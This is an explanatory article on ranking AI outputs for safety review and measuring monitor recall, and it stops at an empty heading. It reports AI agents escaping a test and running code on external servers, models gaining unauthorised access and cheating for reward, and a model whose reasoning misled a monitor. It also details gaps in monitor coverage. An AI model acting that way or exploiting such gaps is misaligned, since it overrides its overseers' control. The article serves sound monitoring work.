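# The reliability of learned rankers that select AI outputs for safety review

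## What a ranker does in safety review

In AI safety review, a ranker is a learned model that scores each output of an AI system. Reviewers use the scores to decide which outputs to read and in what order. An output may be a single chatbot reply or the whole record of an agent's session, including the commands it ran and their results. A violation is an output that careful human graders judge to break the safety policy in force.

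Review has to be selective because people read slowly. Suppose a hypothetical service's model produces 1,000,000 outputs a week, of which 1,000 are violations. At three minutes per output, reading everything would take 50,000 hours, the full working week of 1,250 people. The service employs about 13 reviewers, who can read 10,000 outputs a week, so its review budget is 10,000 readings, or 1% of the outputs. The volume is realistic, since Google DeepMind ran an internal prototype monitor over about a million coding-agent tasks, according to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology news site.

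### From output to action

Suppose a user of the invented service asks for help with a letter, and the model writes one designed to trick an elderly relative out of her savings. The system stores the letter together with the request that led to it. The ranker processes this record and returns a score, say 0.83. The ranker might be a language model prompted to act as a judge, or a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model that wrote the letter. The system then compares the result with a cutoff, the score or rank below which outputs go unread.

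The letter scores above the cutoff and enters the queue. A reviewer reads it against the policy and grades it a violation. Somebody then has to suspend the account, warn the user, or pass the case to the developers who can correct the model. If the letter had scored 0.2, it would have gone unread, like all outputs below the cutoff, and the service would probably never have learned of it unless the relative complained.

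When a ranker wrongly selects a harmless output, a reviewer loses three minutes, whereas the same error by a filter, which blocks outputs before anyone receives them, deprives a customer of an answer. Many more false alarms are therefore acceptable from a ranker than from a filter, as long as reviewers have time to check them.

### A fixed budget or a fixed score

A team can set the cutoff in two ways. It can sort the week's outputs by score and read the top 10,000, or it can choose a score, say 0.7, and flag everything at or above it.

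The difference shows when traffic changes. If traffic doubles to 2,000,000 outputs with the same mix of harmless and harmful, the team with a fixed budget still reads 10,000, which is now the top 0.5% instead of the top 1%. Some outputs that it would have read last week go unread. The team with a fixed threshold of 0.7 gets 20,000 flags instead of 10,000, and half of them are still unread at the end of the week. In a quiet week, the fixed-budget team reads far down the list, into outputs that hardly look suspicious, while the fixed-threshold team runs out of flags to read.

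If reviewers read a fixed number of the highest-scoring outputs, only the order of the scores matters. An update that adds 0.1 to every score leaves them with the same 10,000 outputs. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, the same update also flags everything that used to score between 0.6 and 0.7, which could easily double the queue. A fixed threshold makes sense when every case above it needs a response, however many there are, as with an agent that may have broken out of its test environment. There must then be enough reviewers to handle however many cases are flagged.

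### Counting what the reviewers find

In the invented service, the 10,000 readings turn up 400 violations. The week divides like this:

| | Violations | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Unread | 600 | 989,400 | 990,000 |
| All outputs | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four ratios describe the result:

- The base rate is the share of all outputs that are violations: 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
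- Precision is the share of reviewed outputs that are violations: 400 of 10,000, or 4%.
- Recall is the share of all violations that reviewers get to see: 400 of 1,000, or 40%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the ranker sends to review: 9,600 of 999,000, or just under 1%.

A ranker with 4% precision does 40 times better than chance, since 10,000 outputs picked at random would contain about 10 violations. Reviewers still read 24 harmless outputs for every violation. The highest possible precision at this budget is 10%, because even if a perfect ranker put all 1,000 violations into the queue, the other 9,000 outputs in it would be harmless.

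Accuracy, the share of outputs that the system sorts correctly, is close to useless here because a program that flagged nothing would score 99.9%, higher than the ranker's 98.98%.

For the same ranker, precision also changes with the base rate. If violations fall to 100 a week while recall stays at 40% and the false-positive rate is unchanged, the ranker flags about 9,650 outputs, 40 of them violations, and precision drops to 0.4%. On a laboratory set of 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless outputs, the same ranker flags 400 violations and about 10 harmless outputs, for a precision near 98%. A developer who quotes the 98% figure without the make-up of the test set gives reviewers little idea of the queue they will face.

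The graders' definition of a violation matters as much. According to Diario TI, Google DeepMind reported that most of the events its prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or overeager agents, not adversarial intent. Graders who look only for adversarial intent would call most of those flags false alarms, but graders who apply a rule against unauthorised actions might uphold many of them.

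Reviewers can compute precision from their own grades. Recall is harder to compute because it also depends on the violations in the outputs they didn't read. The invented example assumes there are 600 of these, but a real service would have to estimate the number from random samples.

OpenAI has published figures for an image classifier that illustrate the gap. The classifier scores images for possible child sexual abuse so that reviewers can look at the likeliest ones first. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that, in early internal evaluations, it could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while identifying roughly as many abusive images as the existing system. The images it flagged were also about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second result follows from the first, because getting the same number of finds from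 52% of the readings makes precision 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as high. In the invented service, the equivalent change would be 400 finds from 5,200 readings, which would save labour but leave recall at 40%. Neither of OpenAI's figures measures how many abusive images both systems missed.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

Large developers now run several rankers in a cascade, in which rankers that need little compute pass a subset of outputs on to ones that need more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), posted on 29 October, describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The system monitors AI agents working inside the company for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. OpenAI expanded it after an incident in July 2026, when agents running on an internal research model escaped from a cybersecurity test and ran code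 on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, and Diario TI (2026) describe the layers in detail.

OpenAI's first layer, layer 0, uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI tunes them for high recall and accepts the false alarms. This is usual for the first stage of a cascade, because later stages can discard false alarms but can't recover cases the first one misses.

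As an exception to that rule, OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, because, as Diario TI explains, it is still evaluating whether they catch unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In an invented example, if probes flagged 50,000 of 1,000,000 outputs and caught 950 of the 1,000 violations, 5% of the rest would be 47,500 outputs containing two or three violations. Reviewing them would almost double the next layer's load. This is an inefficient way to catch violations, so the case for it depends on what the sample shows about the probes.

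Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the next layer: internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for its behaviour) on the most advanced models. No probe can drop a case from this traffic, but a much larger model has to read all of it.

Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, tool use and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes as it works). For traffic that skips the probes, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

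If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent at layer 2 can read the monitored agent's full history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI has separate investigators for security cases that may need intervention and for alignment cases that only deserve study. For sensitive workloads, layer 3 checks the transcript against network logs and other records from outside the conversation before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. Without a layer 3, the layer 2 security investigator can alert responders directly.

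High-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes if paging is on. Responders examine the evidence and the affected systems, then contain the incident. Some critical alerts pause the workload automatically. When a training sample triggers a monitor, OpenAI keeps the sample and leaves its reward unchanged, because a model penalised for revealing misconduct in its reasoning might learn to hide it.

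This is a system of flags in the sense used above. The published design sets no cap on cases per week, but human capacity still limits the system. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from running alerts around the clock on every workload. Only alerts from training runs on the most advanced models can wake a responder at any hour. Alerts on other traffic run only during working hours, and those on internal Codex traffic are switched off. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity when nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI does not routinely pass flagged cases from customers' use of its models to its own human reviewers. The system can pause a conversation and give the user information to review, and business customers can route alerts to their own security teams.

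Google DeepMind's control roadmap of June 2026 proposes to judge monitoring by coverage, detection capability and response time. Of these, OpenAI has said most about response time. It replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its current monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. In September the live system flagged, within 15 minutes, a training run that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and no independent validation of it has been published. Neither result can be used to estimate how many cases the monitors miss, because OpenAI already knew about the first incident and the monitors caught the second.

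OpenAI says that for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools. Gaps in this coverage limit recall because a ranker can't flag outputs it never receives. The July incident began in evaluations where OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running, so those outputs were never scored. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that tested the system as it stood up to 21 July, found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If violations are spread evenly and a tenth of outputs never reach the ranker, one that finds 40% of the violations in the outputs it scores will find only 36% of all violations.

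There is little evidence on how well the monitors detect cases. OpenAI says that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more cases than those built on two sibling models, but acknowledges that it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no numerical detection rates, so recall is unreported. The press accounts do not give precision or a false-positive rate either, although false alarms are the reason alerts are restricted.

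### Anthropic's transcript review

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does more of its checking afterward. Diario TI, drawing on the company's August 2026 risk report, describes an automated system that reviews transcripts of internal use. The monitors are weaker models than the ones they check. A separate monitor searches training data for cases where a model got its reward by cheating.

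Some of Anthropic's traffic gets only random sampling, at a reported rate of 0.2%. OpenAI's 5% sample is drawn from outputs that its probes have already checked and left unflagged, whereas Anthropic's sample is the only review this part of its traffic receives. Expected recall there cannot exceed 0.2%, however good the monitor, because the transcripts are chosen at random. If the whole of the invented service were sampled at this rate, the monitor would review 2,000 outputs, including about two violations. The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, fell within this sampled traffic.

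Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use happens in monitored settings, but it doesn't publish coverage percentages. It responds more slowly than OpenAI. METR reviewed the August report in October and found that human review ran days behind. METR also judged the risk to be low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and less because of the safeguards.

The closest figure to a detection rate comes from METR and concerns a single incident with a model called Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's chain of thought and about 50% when it could not, probably because the model's justifications for its actions misled the monitor. Neither percentage measures recall over Anthropic's traffic. Even for this incident, the detection rate depends on whether one counts actions or sessions. In a session with 200 bad actions, flagging 1% would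 produce two flags, which may be enough to bring the whole session to a reviewer.

The lack of recall figures matters more once a company treats its flags as a measurement. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of the company's three ways of measuring alignment, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits. A count of flagged violations depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how much of the misbehaviour the ranker catches. If the invented service found 300 violations next week instead of 400, its model might have improved or its ranker might have got worse, and nobody could tell which without an estimate of recall.

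## Collecting human grades to test against

To estimate recall, a team needs outputs whose status it knows without relying on the ranker. It gets them by having people carefully grade a sample and keeping the results as a reference set. This takes longer per output than routine review. If three people grade 5,000 outputs and each spends three minutes per output, the grading takes 750 hours, or nearly 19 weeks of one person's full-time work.

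### Writing the policy and drawing the sample

Graders first need a written policy that defines what counts as a violation and which part of the record to judge. For the scam letter in the invented service, graders might, under the policy, judge the model's reply and ignore whether the user sent the letter. If the team also wants severity grades, each step on the scale needs a description, say from 0 for harmless to 3 for a threat to someone's life. Without descriptions, some raters may use only the ends of the scale while others bunch their scores around one point, as *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) notes.

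A short pilot exposes vague wording in the guidelines before the main grading begins. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classifiers, six annotators first graded the same 30 prompts, and the researchers finalized the guidelines after seeing which cases were ambiguous.

Next, the team draws the outputs. It can't measure recall from the 10,000 that reviewers have already graded, because the ranker selected every violation in that set. Measured recall would be 400 out of 400, or 100%, when the true figure is 40%. A ranker that found only 50 violations would also get 100% on its own queue.

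The sample therefore has to include outputs from below the cutoff. A simple random sample of 5,000 outputs from the invented service would include them, but it would contain only about five violations. The team could instead grade 500 of the 10,000 outputs in the queue and 4,500 of the 990,000 below it, and record both sampling rates. Each graded output from the queue then represents 20 outputs, and each one from below represents 220. On average, this sample would contain 20 violations from the queue and two or three from below it, so the recall estimate would still be imprecise, but it would no longer be 100% by construction.

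*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) sampled 76 responses that an LLM judge (a language model acting as grader) had labelled safe and 76 that it had labelled unsafe. Human annotators reversed 11.33% of the unsafe labels on average, but only 1.67% of the safe ones. This is enough to show that the judge was strict, but it is weak evidence about recall, because 1.67% of 76 is only about one response per annotator, while the same rate over 990,000 unread outputs would mean some 16,500 violations.

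Sets built for training can be biased in a different way. The six annotators in *Paved with True Intents* went on to label only prompts that a group of models had scored between 0.35 and 0.65. A classifier can learn a lot from each grade on these borderline prompts, but testing on them gives no information about violations that scored 0.1. Each annotator also labeled a different slice of that range, so a strict annotator could have made their slice look more harmful than it was.

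### Grading blind and settling disputes

Several people then grade each output without seeing the ranker's score or one another's grades. A grader who sees a score of 0.83 may look harder for a violation, and any resulting agreement with the ranker would partly reflect the score's influence on the grader.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) includes an example of this influence. Raters had to guess which of two chatbot replies about music and hormones a user had preferred. Three raters working alone all guessed correctly. Three others read AI-written comments that praised the closing paragraph of the wrong reply, and all three chose that reply. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often such help misleads people.

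Each output needs more than one human grader. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a single grader agreed with the automated labels on 72 of 105 responses (68.6%), but on only 5 of the 27 that the grader had labeled "safe help". With only one grader, nobody can tell whether they disagreed because the automated judge was wrong, the grader was unusual or the category was vague.

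The procedure in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phone apps, is a good example to follow. Two experts graded 198 outputs without seeing the model's name, the automated scores or each other's judgments. The researchers asked them to mark uncertain cases, and calculated agreement from their grades before a third expert settled the disputes. This order matters because graders who have already discussed their differences will appear to agree more than they originally did.

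Adjudication gives each output a final label, but the team should also keep the original grades, which record how hard each case was. Finally, the team has to keep the whole set out of training, because a ranker trained on the graded outputs can do well by memorising them. Near copies cause the same problem, so if a user asked for the scam letter five times, all five versions belong on the same side of the split. Rewriting a judge's prompt to improve its results on the set is also a form of training, so a team that does this needs fresh outputs for the final test.

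### Measuring agreement

Suppose two graders at the invented service independently grade 200 outputs, chosen so that violations are common:

| | Second grader: violation | Second grader: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: violation | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First grader: harmless | 20 | 130 | 150 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

They agree on 170 outputs, or 85%. Some of that agreement would occur even if they graded at random, because both call most outputs harmless. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

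κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The first grader calls 25% of outputs violations and the second calls 30%. If their choices were unrelated, both would say "violation" on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of outputs and "harmless" on 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%. These add up to a pₑ of 0.60, so κ is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when the graders agree less often than chance would predict. Researchers often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but that label is only a convention. Kappa also shifts with the base rate in the sample.

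Weighted kappa is a better measure of agreement than ordinary kappa when two people grade on an ordered scale. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, ordinary kappa penalises a 2 against a 3 as heavily as a 0 against a 3. Weighted kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, with each disagreement weighted by its size. Linear weights count a gap of three grades three times as heavily as a gap of one, and quadratic weights count it nine times as heavily.

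Weighting can change kappa considerably. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compares GPT-4o's labels with human annotators' labels. On misinformation prompts, weighting raised kappa from 0.59 to 0.71, which suggests that many disagreements were near misses. The overall average rose only from 0.64 to 0.67. A team should also publish the unweighted figure, because the weights determine how much a near miss counts.

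Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of graders, allows for missing grades, and can account for the order of grades on a scale. Alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the average disagreement between grades of the same output and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the grades were shuffled among outputs. Alpha would be the natural measure if the invented service's 13 reviewers divided up a reference set so that any three of them graded each output.

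### How much safety graders disagree

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large measurement of the gap between safety experts and ordinary raters. The researchers had 123 US raters judge each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, then removed 19 raters for poor work. The majority vote of the remaining 104 differed from the experts' label on 34% of the conversations. The experts called 30% unsafe that the majority called safe, and the reverse happened on 4%. A ranker that followed the experts perfectly would therefore seem to raise about 105 false alarms if a team tested it against the majority vote.

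A later paper, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), compares groups within the crowd. It reports harm grades for 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images from 637 raters in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. Between 20 and 30 raters graded each pair on a five-point scale. The raters' overall reliability was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had favoured pairs that divided trained raters, so ordinary traffic would probably produce more agreement. The group differences were statistically clear but modest. A Black rater gave a higher score for personal harm than a White rater with probability 0.57, and a woman gave a higher one than a man with probability 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if a team balanced its graders by background.

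Experts also disagree when grading. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to grade 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales, after 90 minutes of joint practice. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the grades that reflects differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the customary minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on those about ADHD.

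These coefficients often overstate how far apart the psychiatrists were. The average deviation was about 0.60 of a point in the most disputed categories and 0.46 in the least disputed. An intraclass correlation also falls when most responses deserve similar grades, even if the graders differ no more than before. Still, some gaps were wide. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 because few reminded the user that they were talking to an AI. A colleague thought a response only had to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

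Graders agree much more when the question is narrow. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two annotators used a fixed rubric to decide whether a response refused a harmful request and whether it was unsafe. They agreed on the unsafe label for 182 of 183 responses, for a kappa of 0.963. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters who were not clinicians also reached substantial agreement about responses to users with psychosis, using criteria that clinicians had helped to write. The studies graded different material, so the differences in agreement can't be attributed entirely to the wording of the question.

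A written rule helps annotators less with responses than with queries. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten annotators per item received the relevant safety rule and decided whether the text broke it. Individual annotators matched the dataset's automatic label on 88.1% of the original queries but only 72.6% of the models' responses, which are the kind of text that rankers of AI outputs have to judge.

### Separating mistakes from differences of judgment

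A low kappa does not show why graders disagree, and the remedy depends on the cause. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement: failures to follow the task, ambiguity in the policy, and differences in values. They fitted a set of simple rules to each rater's labels for the DICES conversations, such as "unsafe if the user raises topic X and the model changes the subject". They then looked for rules in a rater's set that were missing from a set fitted to the experts' labels.

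Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. They had misread the task, and clearer instructions would fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without correcting the user. The policy didn't cover this, so its writers had to decide whether it was acceptable. The method only approximates a rater's reasoning. In tests on labels from language models, rules of this kind reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels.

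To find careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues looked for people who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but they acknowledged that error and sincere disagreement remain hard to separate. A further check that adds little work is to put some outputs in a grader's queue twice. A grader who gives the same output a 0 on Monday and a 3 on Thursday is probably making mistakes, while one who gives it a 3 both times when colleagues give it a 1 probably reads the policy differently.

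### Majority labels and the spread of grades

Majority voting works well against random mistakes. If three graders are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) supports this with data on German TikTok comments about hate speech. Individual crowd workers agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.47), but an expert who had not seen their labels matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of 120 items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

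Voting doesn't correct errors that graders share, and it hides disagreements of principle. In Jafari and colleagues' study, one psychiatrist gave a 4 on the boundaries scale in 170 cases, and another gave the same response a 2 in 163 of them. Averaging those two grades gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist supports. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES had recognisable concerns about conversations that the overall majority called safe. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that models that account for the individual rater predict harm judgments better than models of the consensus, though its raters were all in the US and judged prompts, not outputs.

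A team testing a ranker needs both a single label for each output and the individual grades behind it. The team needs the single label to count violations, and can get it from a majority vote or an adjudicator. But under a majority vote, an output that three out of ten graders consider severe gets the same label as one that nobody objects to, even though the first may deserve a reviewer's time more. If the team keeps every grade with the grader's identity, it can calculate recall under several definitions of a violation and see whether its choice of ranker depends on the definition.

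Combining grades becomes riskier when a policy has several criteria. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare two AI responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and each give an overall verdict. The researchers applied a fixed rule that a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. With a rater's own criterion scores, the rule contradicted that rater's verdict in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). With the mean of the other three raters' scores instead, it contradicted the same verdicts in 780 comparisons (28.8%). A single peer's scores produced a similar gap on 2,175 comparisons, so averaging was not the cause.

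MultiPref contains preference data, not safety data, so the 28.8% is not an estimate of disagreement about violations. The 0.6% may also be too low, since the same person gave the criterion scores and the verdict and could have made them consistent. The audit measures agreement with one rater, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the peers were wrong. It does give a safety team good reason to ask each grader for an overall verdict as well as the separate criterion scores, because a grader may reject a verdict calculated from other people's scores.

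### The limit on what a ranker can show

Mistakes in the reference set count against the ranker. Suppose a set contains 100 true violations and 900 harmless outputs, and the graders catch 90% of the violations but mislabel 2% of the harmless outputs. They record 90 + 18 = 108 violations. A perfect ranker that flags exactly the 100 true violations would have a measured precision of 90% and recall of 90 out of 108, or 83%. It could improve both figures only by copying the graders' mistakes.

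The effect is much larger at a realistic base rate. A random sample of 10,000 outputs from the invented service contains 10 violations. The same graders would catch nine of them and mislabel about 200 harmless outputs, so the perfect ranker's measured recall would be 9 out of 209, or 4%. The team can correct most of this error with little extra work by having more people read each of the 209 outputs that a first grader called a violation.

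Agreement between people is therefore a rough benchmark for a model's agreement with people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which is about how chatbots react to disagreement rather than about safety, reports a kappa of 0.54 between two human annotators on how far a chatbot had revised its claim. An LLM judge reached 0.52 with the human labels. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), LLM judges agreed with three human annotators on 80 safety examples at least as well as the humans agreed with one another. The paper uses this result to support replacing people with the judges. It also means that the test can hardly show whether another judge is better.

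A ranker can score above the benchmark, because a label based on several people contains less random error than one person's grade. In the TikTok study, the expert had a kappa of 0.73 with the crowd's majority but an average of 0.65 with its individual members. Adding graders can therefore reveal improvements in a ranker that would be missed with single grades.

When human graders agree closely, the ranker's own errors are easier to see. The two annotators in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* had a kappa of 0.963 on unsafe responses, while two LLM judges reached only 0.780 and 0.755 against the final human labels. Most of the judges' errors were false alarms, which a better judge could avoid. When human graders have a kappa of only 0.54, a team may gain more from rewriting the policy than from replacing the ranker.

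## Choosing a ranker and the kind of score it gives

Once the team behind the invented service has a reference set, it can compare candidate rankers. It could use a fine-tuned classifier, an LLM judge that scores outputs from 1 to 10, the probability a judge assigns to its verdict, comparisons between pairs of outputs, or an activation probe. These options differ in their inputs and in what their scores mean, and their running costs differ by factors of thousands.

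### Fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that a team has trained further on graded examples so that it scores text instead of writing it. Its input is the request and the output. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built several to pick out conversations in which an AI's answer could lead to serious harm. They replaced the layer that predicts the model's next word with a simple classifying layer and trained the whole model on synthetic examples.

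The classifier gives each output a raw score s, which can be any number. The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns it into a value p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the pointwise log loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the graders called the output a violation and 0 if they didn't, and the logarithm is natural. The loss is "pointwise" because it treats each output separately. For the scam letter, which is a violation, a p of 0.83 gives a loss of 0.19, a p of 0.2 gives 1.61, and a p of 0.01 gives 4.61. Confident mistakes therefore have the most influence on training.

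After training, p estimates how likely graders are to call the output a violation, but only for traffic with the same mix of violations and non-violations as the training set. If half the training examples were violations, p will be far too high for a service where one output in a thousand is a violation, though this doesn't necessarily make the ranking less accurate.

A classifier is cheap to run. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of how chatbots refuse requests, priced a small classifier built on a 7-billion-parameter model at about $0.005 per 1,000 items, against about $10 for GPT-4o with a long prompt. At those prices, which are now two years old, scoring the invented service's million weekly outputs would cost $5 with the classifier and $10,000 with GPT-4o. The study found that the classifier agreed with the majority of human annotators on 52.47% of items, and the best LLM agreed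 with them on 52.10%. The main expense of a classifier is the graded training data, some of which the team has to replace whenever the policy changes.

### Judges that score from 1 to 10

An LLM judge needs no training. The team gives a language model the policy, the request and the output, and asks it to rate the violation from 1 to 10. When the policy changes, the team edits the prompt. The judge can also explain its score, which may save a reviewer time.

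The score is a number that the model writes, so a 7 has no fixed meaning, and a new prompt or an updated model can shift the whole scale. The middle of the scale is the least dependable part. When McKenzie and colleagues built their datasets, they had GPT-4o score the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10 and discarded everything from 4 to 7 as ambiguous. This is sensible for getting clean test data, but a review team can't discard its ambiguous outputs.

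Some judges return only a yes or a no. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used Gemini models this way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such a judge has no cutoff to adjust, so a team using one has to accept whatever false-positive rate the prompt produces.

### Ties at the top of the scale

A 10-point judge can have the same problem. Suppose it gives a 10 to 900 of the service's 1,000 violations, but also to 3% of the harmless outputs, or 29,970. The strictest cutoff, which flags only outputs that scored 10, then has a false-positive rate of 3%, and lower cutoffs can't reduce it because they flag those outputs too.

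The reviewers now have 30,870 outputs tied for 10,000 places. If the system picks among them at random, each has a 32% chance of being read, and the reviewers can expect to see about 292 violations. Recall is then only 29%, even though the judge gave its top score to 90% of the violations. Picking in order of arrival could be worse, since the reviewers might read everything from Monday and nothing from the weekend.

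A team can break some ties by running the judge several times, with some randomness in its answers, and averaging the scores. Five runs allow 46 possible averages instead of 10 possible scores. An output that gets 10, 9, 10, 8 and 10 averages 9.4 and ranks below one that gets a 10 every time. Outputs that always get a 10 remain tied, however many times the judge is run.

The team can save money by rerunning only the tied outputs. Four more runs on each of the 30,870 would take about 123,000 calls, compared with 4 million for the whole week's traffic. But a violation that happened to get a 9 on the first run would never be rescored.

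Token probabilities can break ties with a single call. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of one), it assigns a probability to every token it might write. Suppose the judge gives 10 a probability of 0.6, 9 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.1 for one output. The expected score is 6 + 2.7 + 0.8 = 9.5. For a second output, it gives 10 a probability of 0.95 and 9 a probability of 0.05, so the expected score is 9.95. If the judge always writes its most probable score, both outputs get a 10, but the expected scores rank the second higher. This only works if the team can see the probabilities, which some commercial providers don't disclose.

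### The probability of a verdict

The team can also drop the 10-point scale, ask whether the output is a violation, and use the probability of "yes" as the score. McKenzie and colleagues did this without letting the model write anything. They gave it the conversation and two possible continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and calculated how likely the model was to produce each. If a and b are the logarithms of those two likelihoods, the score is:

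p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With a = −1 and b = −3, p is 0.88. The model can't refuse to answer, because it doesn't write the answer itself. The researchers had found that refusals were a common problem with this material. The method takes about as much compute as any other judge of the same size that reads the text once.

These scores rarely tie, and they are the same on every run. Nobody has fitted them to human grades, although they look like a trained classifier's probabilities. A score of 0.88 measures how strongly the model favours one continuation over the other, and graders might find violations in far fewer than 88% of outputs with that score.

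Ties can return if the judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The reasoning has often determined the answer by the time the judge reaches the word "yes", so the probability of that word is close to 1. The team can then have the judge reason through each case several times and average the results, which takes several times as much compute.

### Comparing outputs in pairs

The invented team's severity grades go from 0 to 3, and a ranker trained only to separate violations from harmless outputs ignores the difference between a 1 and a 3. Pairwise training can use it. The model still reads one output at a time and gives it a score, but the loss depends on two outputs. If graders put output i above output j, the pairwise logistic loss, also called the RankNet loss, is:

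L = −log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) = log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The term σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) is the model's probability that i belongs above j.

Suppose the scam letter has a score of 1.0 and a harmless letter to a bank has 1.5, so the two are in the wrong order. The difference of −0.5 gives a probability of the correct order of σ(−0.5) = 0.38 and a loss of 0.97. The slope of the loss gives the size of the correction, 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. With a step size of 0.5, the update raises the scam letter's score by 0.31 and lowers the other by the same amount. The scores are now 1.31 and 1.19, the order is correct, and the loss is 0.63. In practice, training changes the model's weights rather than the scores directly, so the scores of other outputs that resemble either letter change too. If the scam letter had been 4 points ahead, the same step would have changed each score by only 0.01.

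The ranker's loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. A score of 1.31 therefore means nothing by itself, and a team that wants a fixed threshold has to work out separately what the scores correspond to. Scoring new outputs takes as much compute as it does with a fine-tuned classifier.

A team can instead ask an LLM judge which of two outputs is worse. This requires no training, but it takes many calls, and the answer can depend on which output comes first. Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, tested the method on search results and found that swapping the two documents reversed the model's choice in 20.6% of pairs. Asking in both orders doubles the number of calls. They got good results by asking once per pair in a random order, which tends to cancel out the bias over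 many pairs.

Standard sorting methods needed 941 to 1,669 calls to the larger of two models to find the best 10 of 100 documents. Methods that chose each comparison based on earlier results needed 184 to 345. Their rankings were slightly worse, averaging 55.0 to 57.3 on a 100-point measure of the top ten, against 56.8 to 60.4 for sorting. Even two or three calls per item would be expensive for a million outputs, so comparisons make more sense for the invented service near the review cutoff, where they affect which outputs people read.

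### Activation probes

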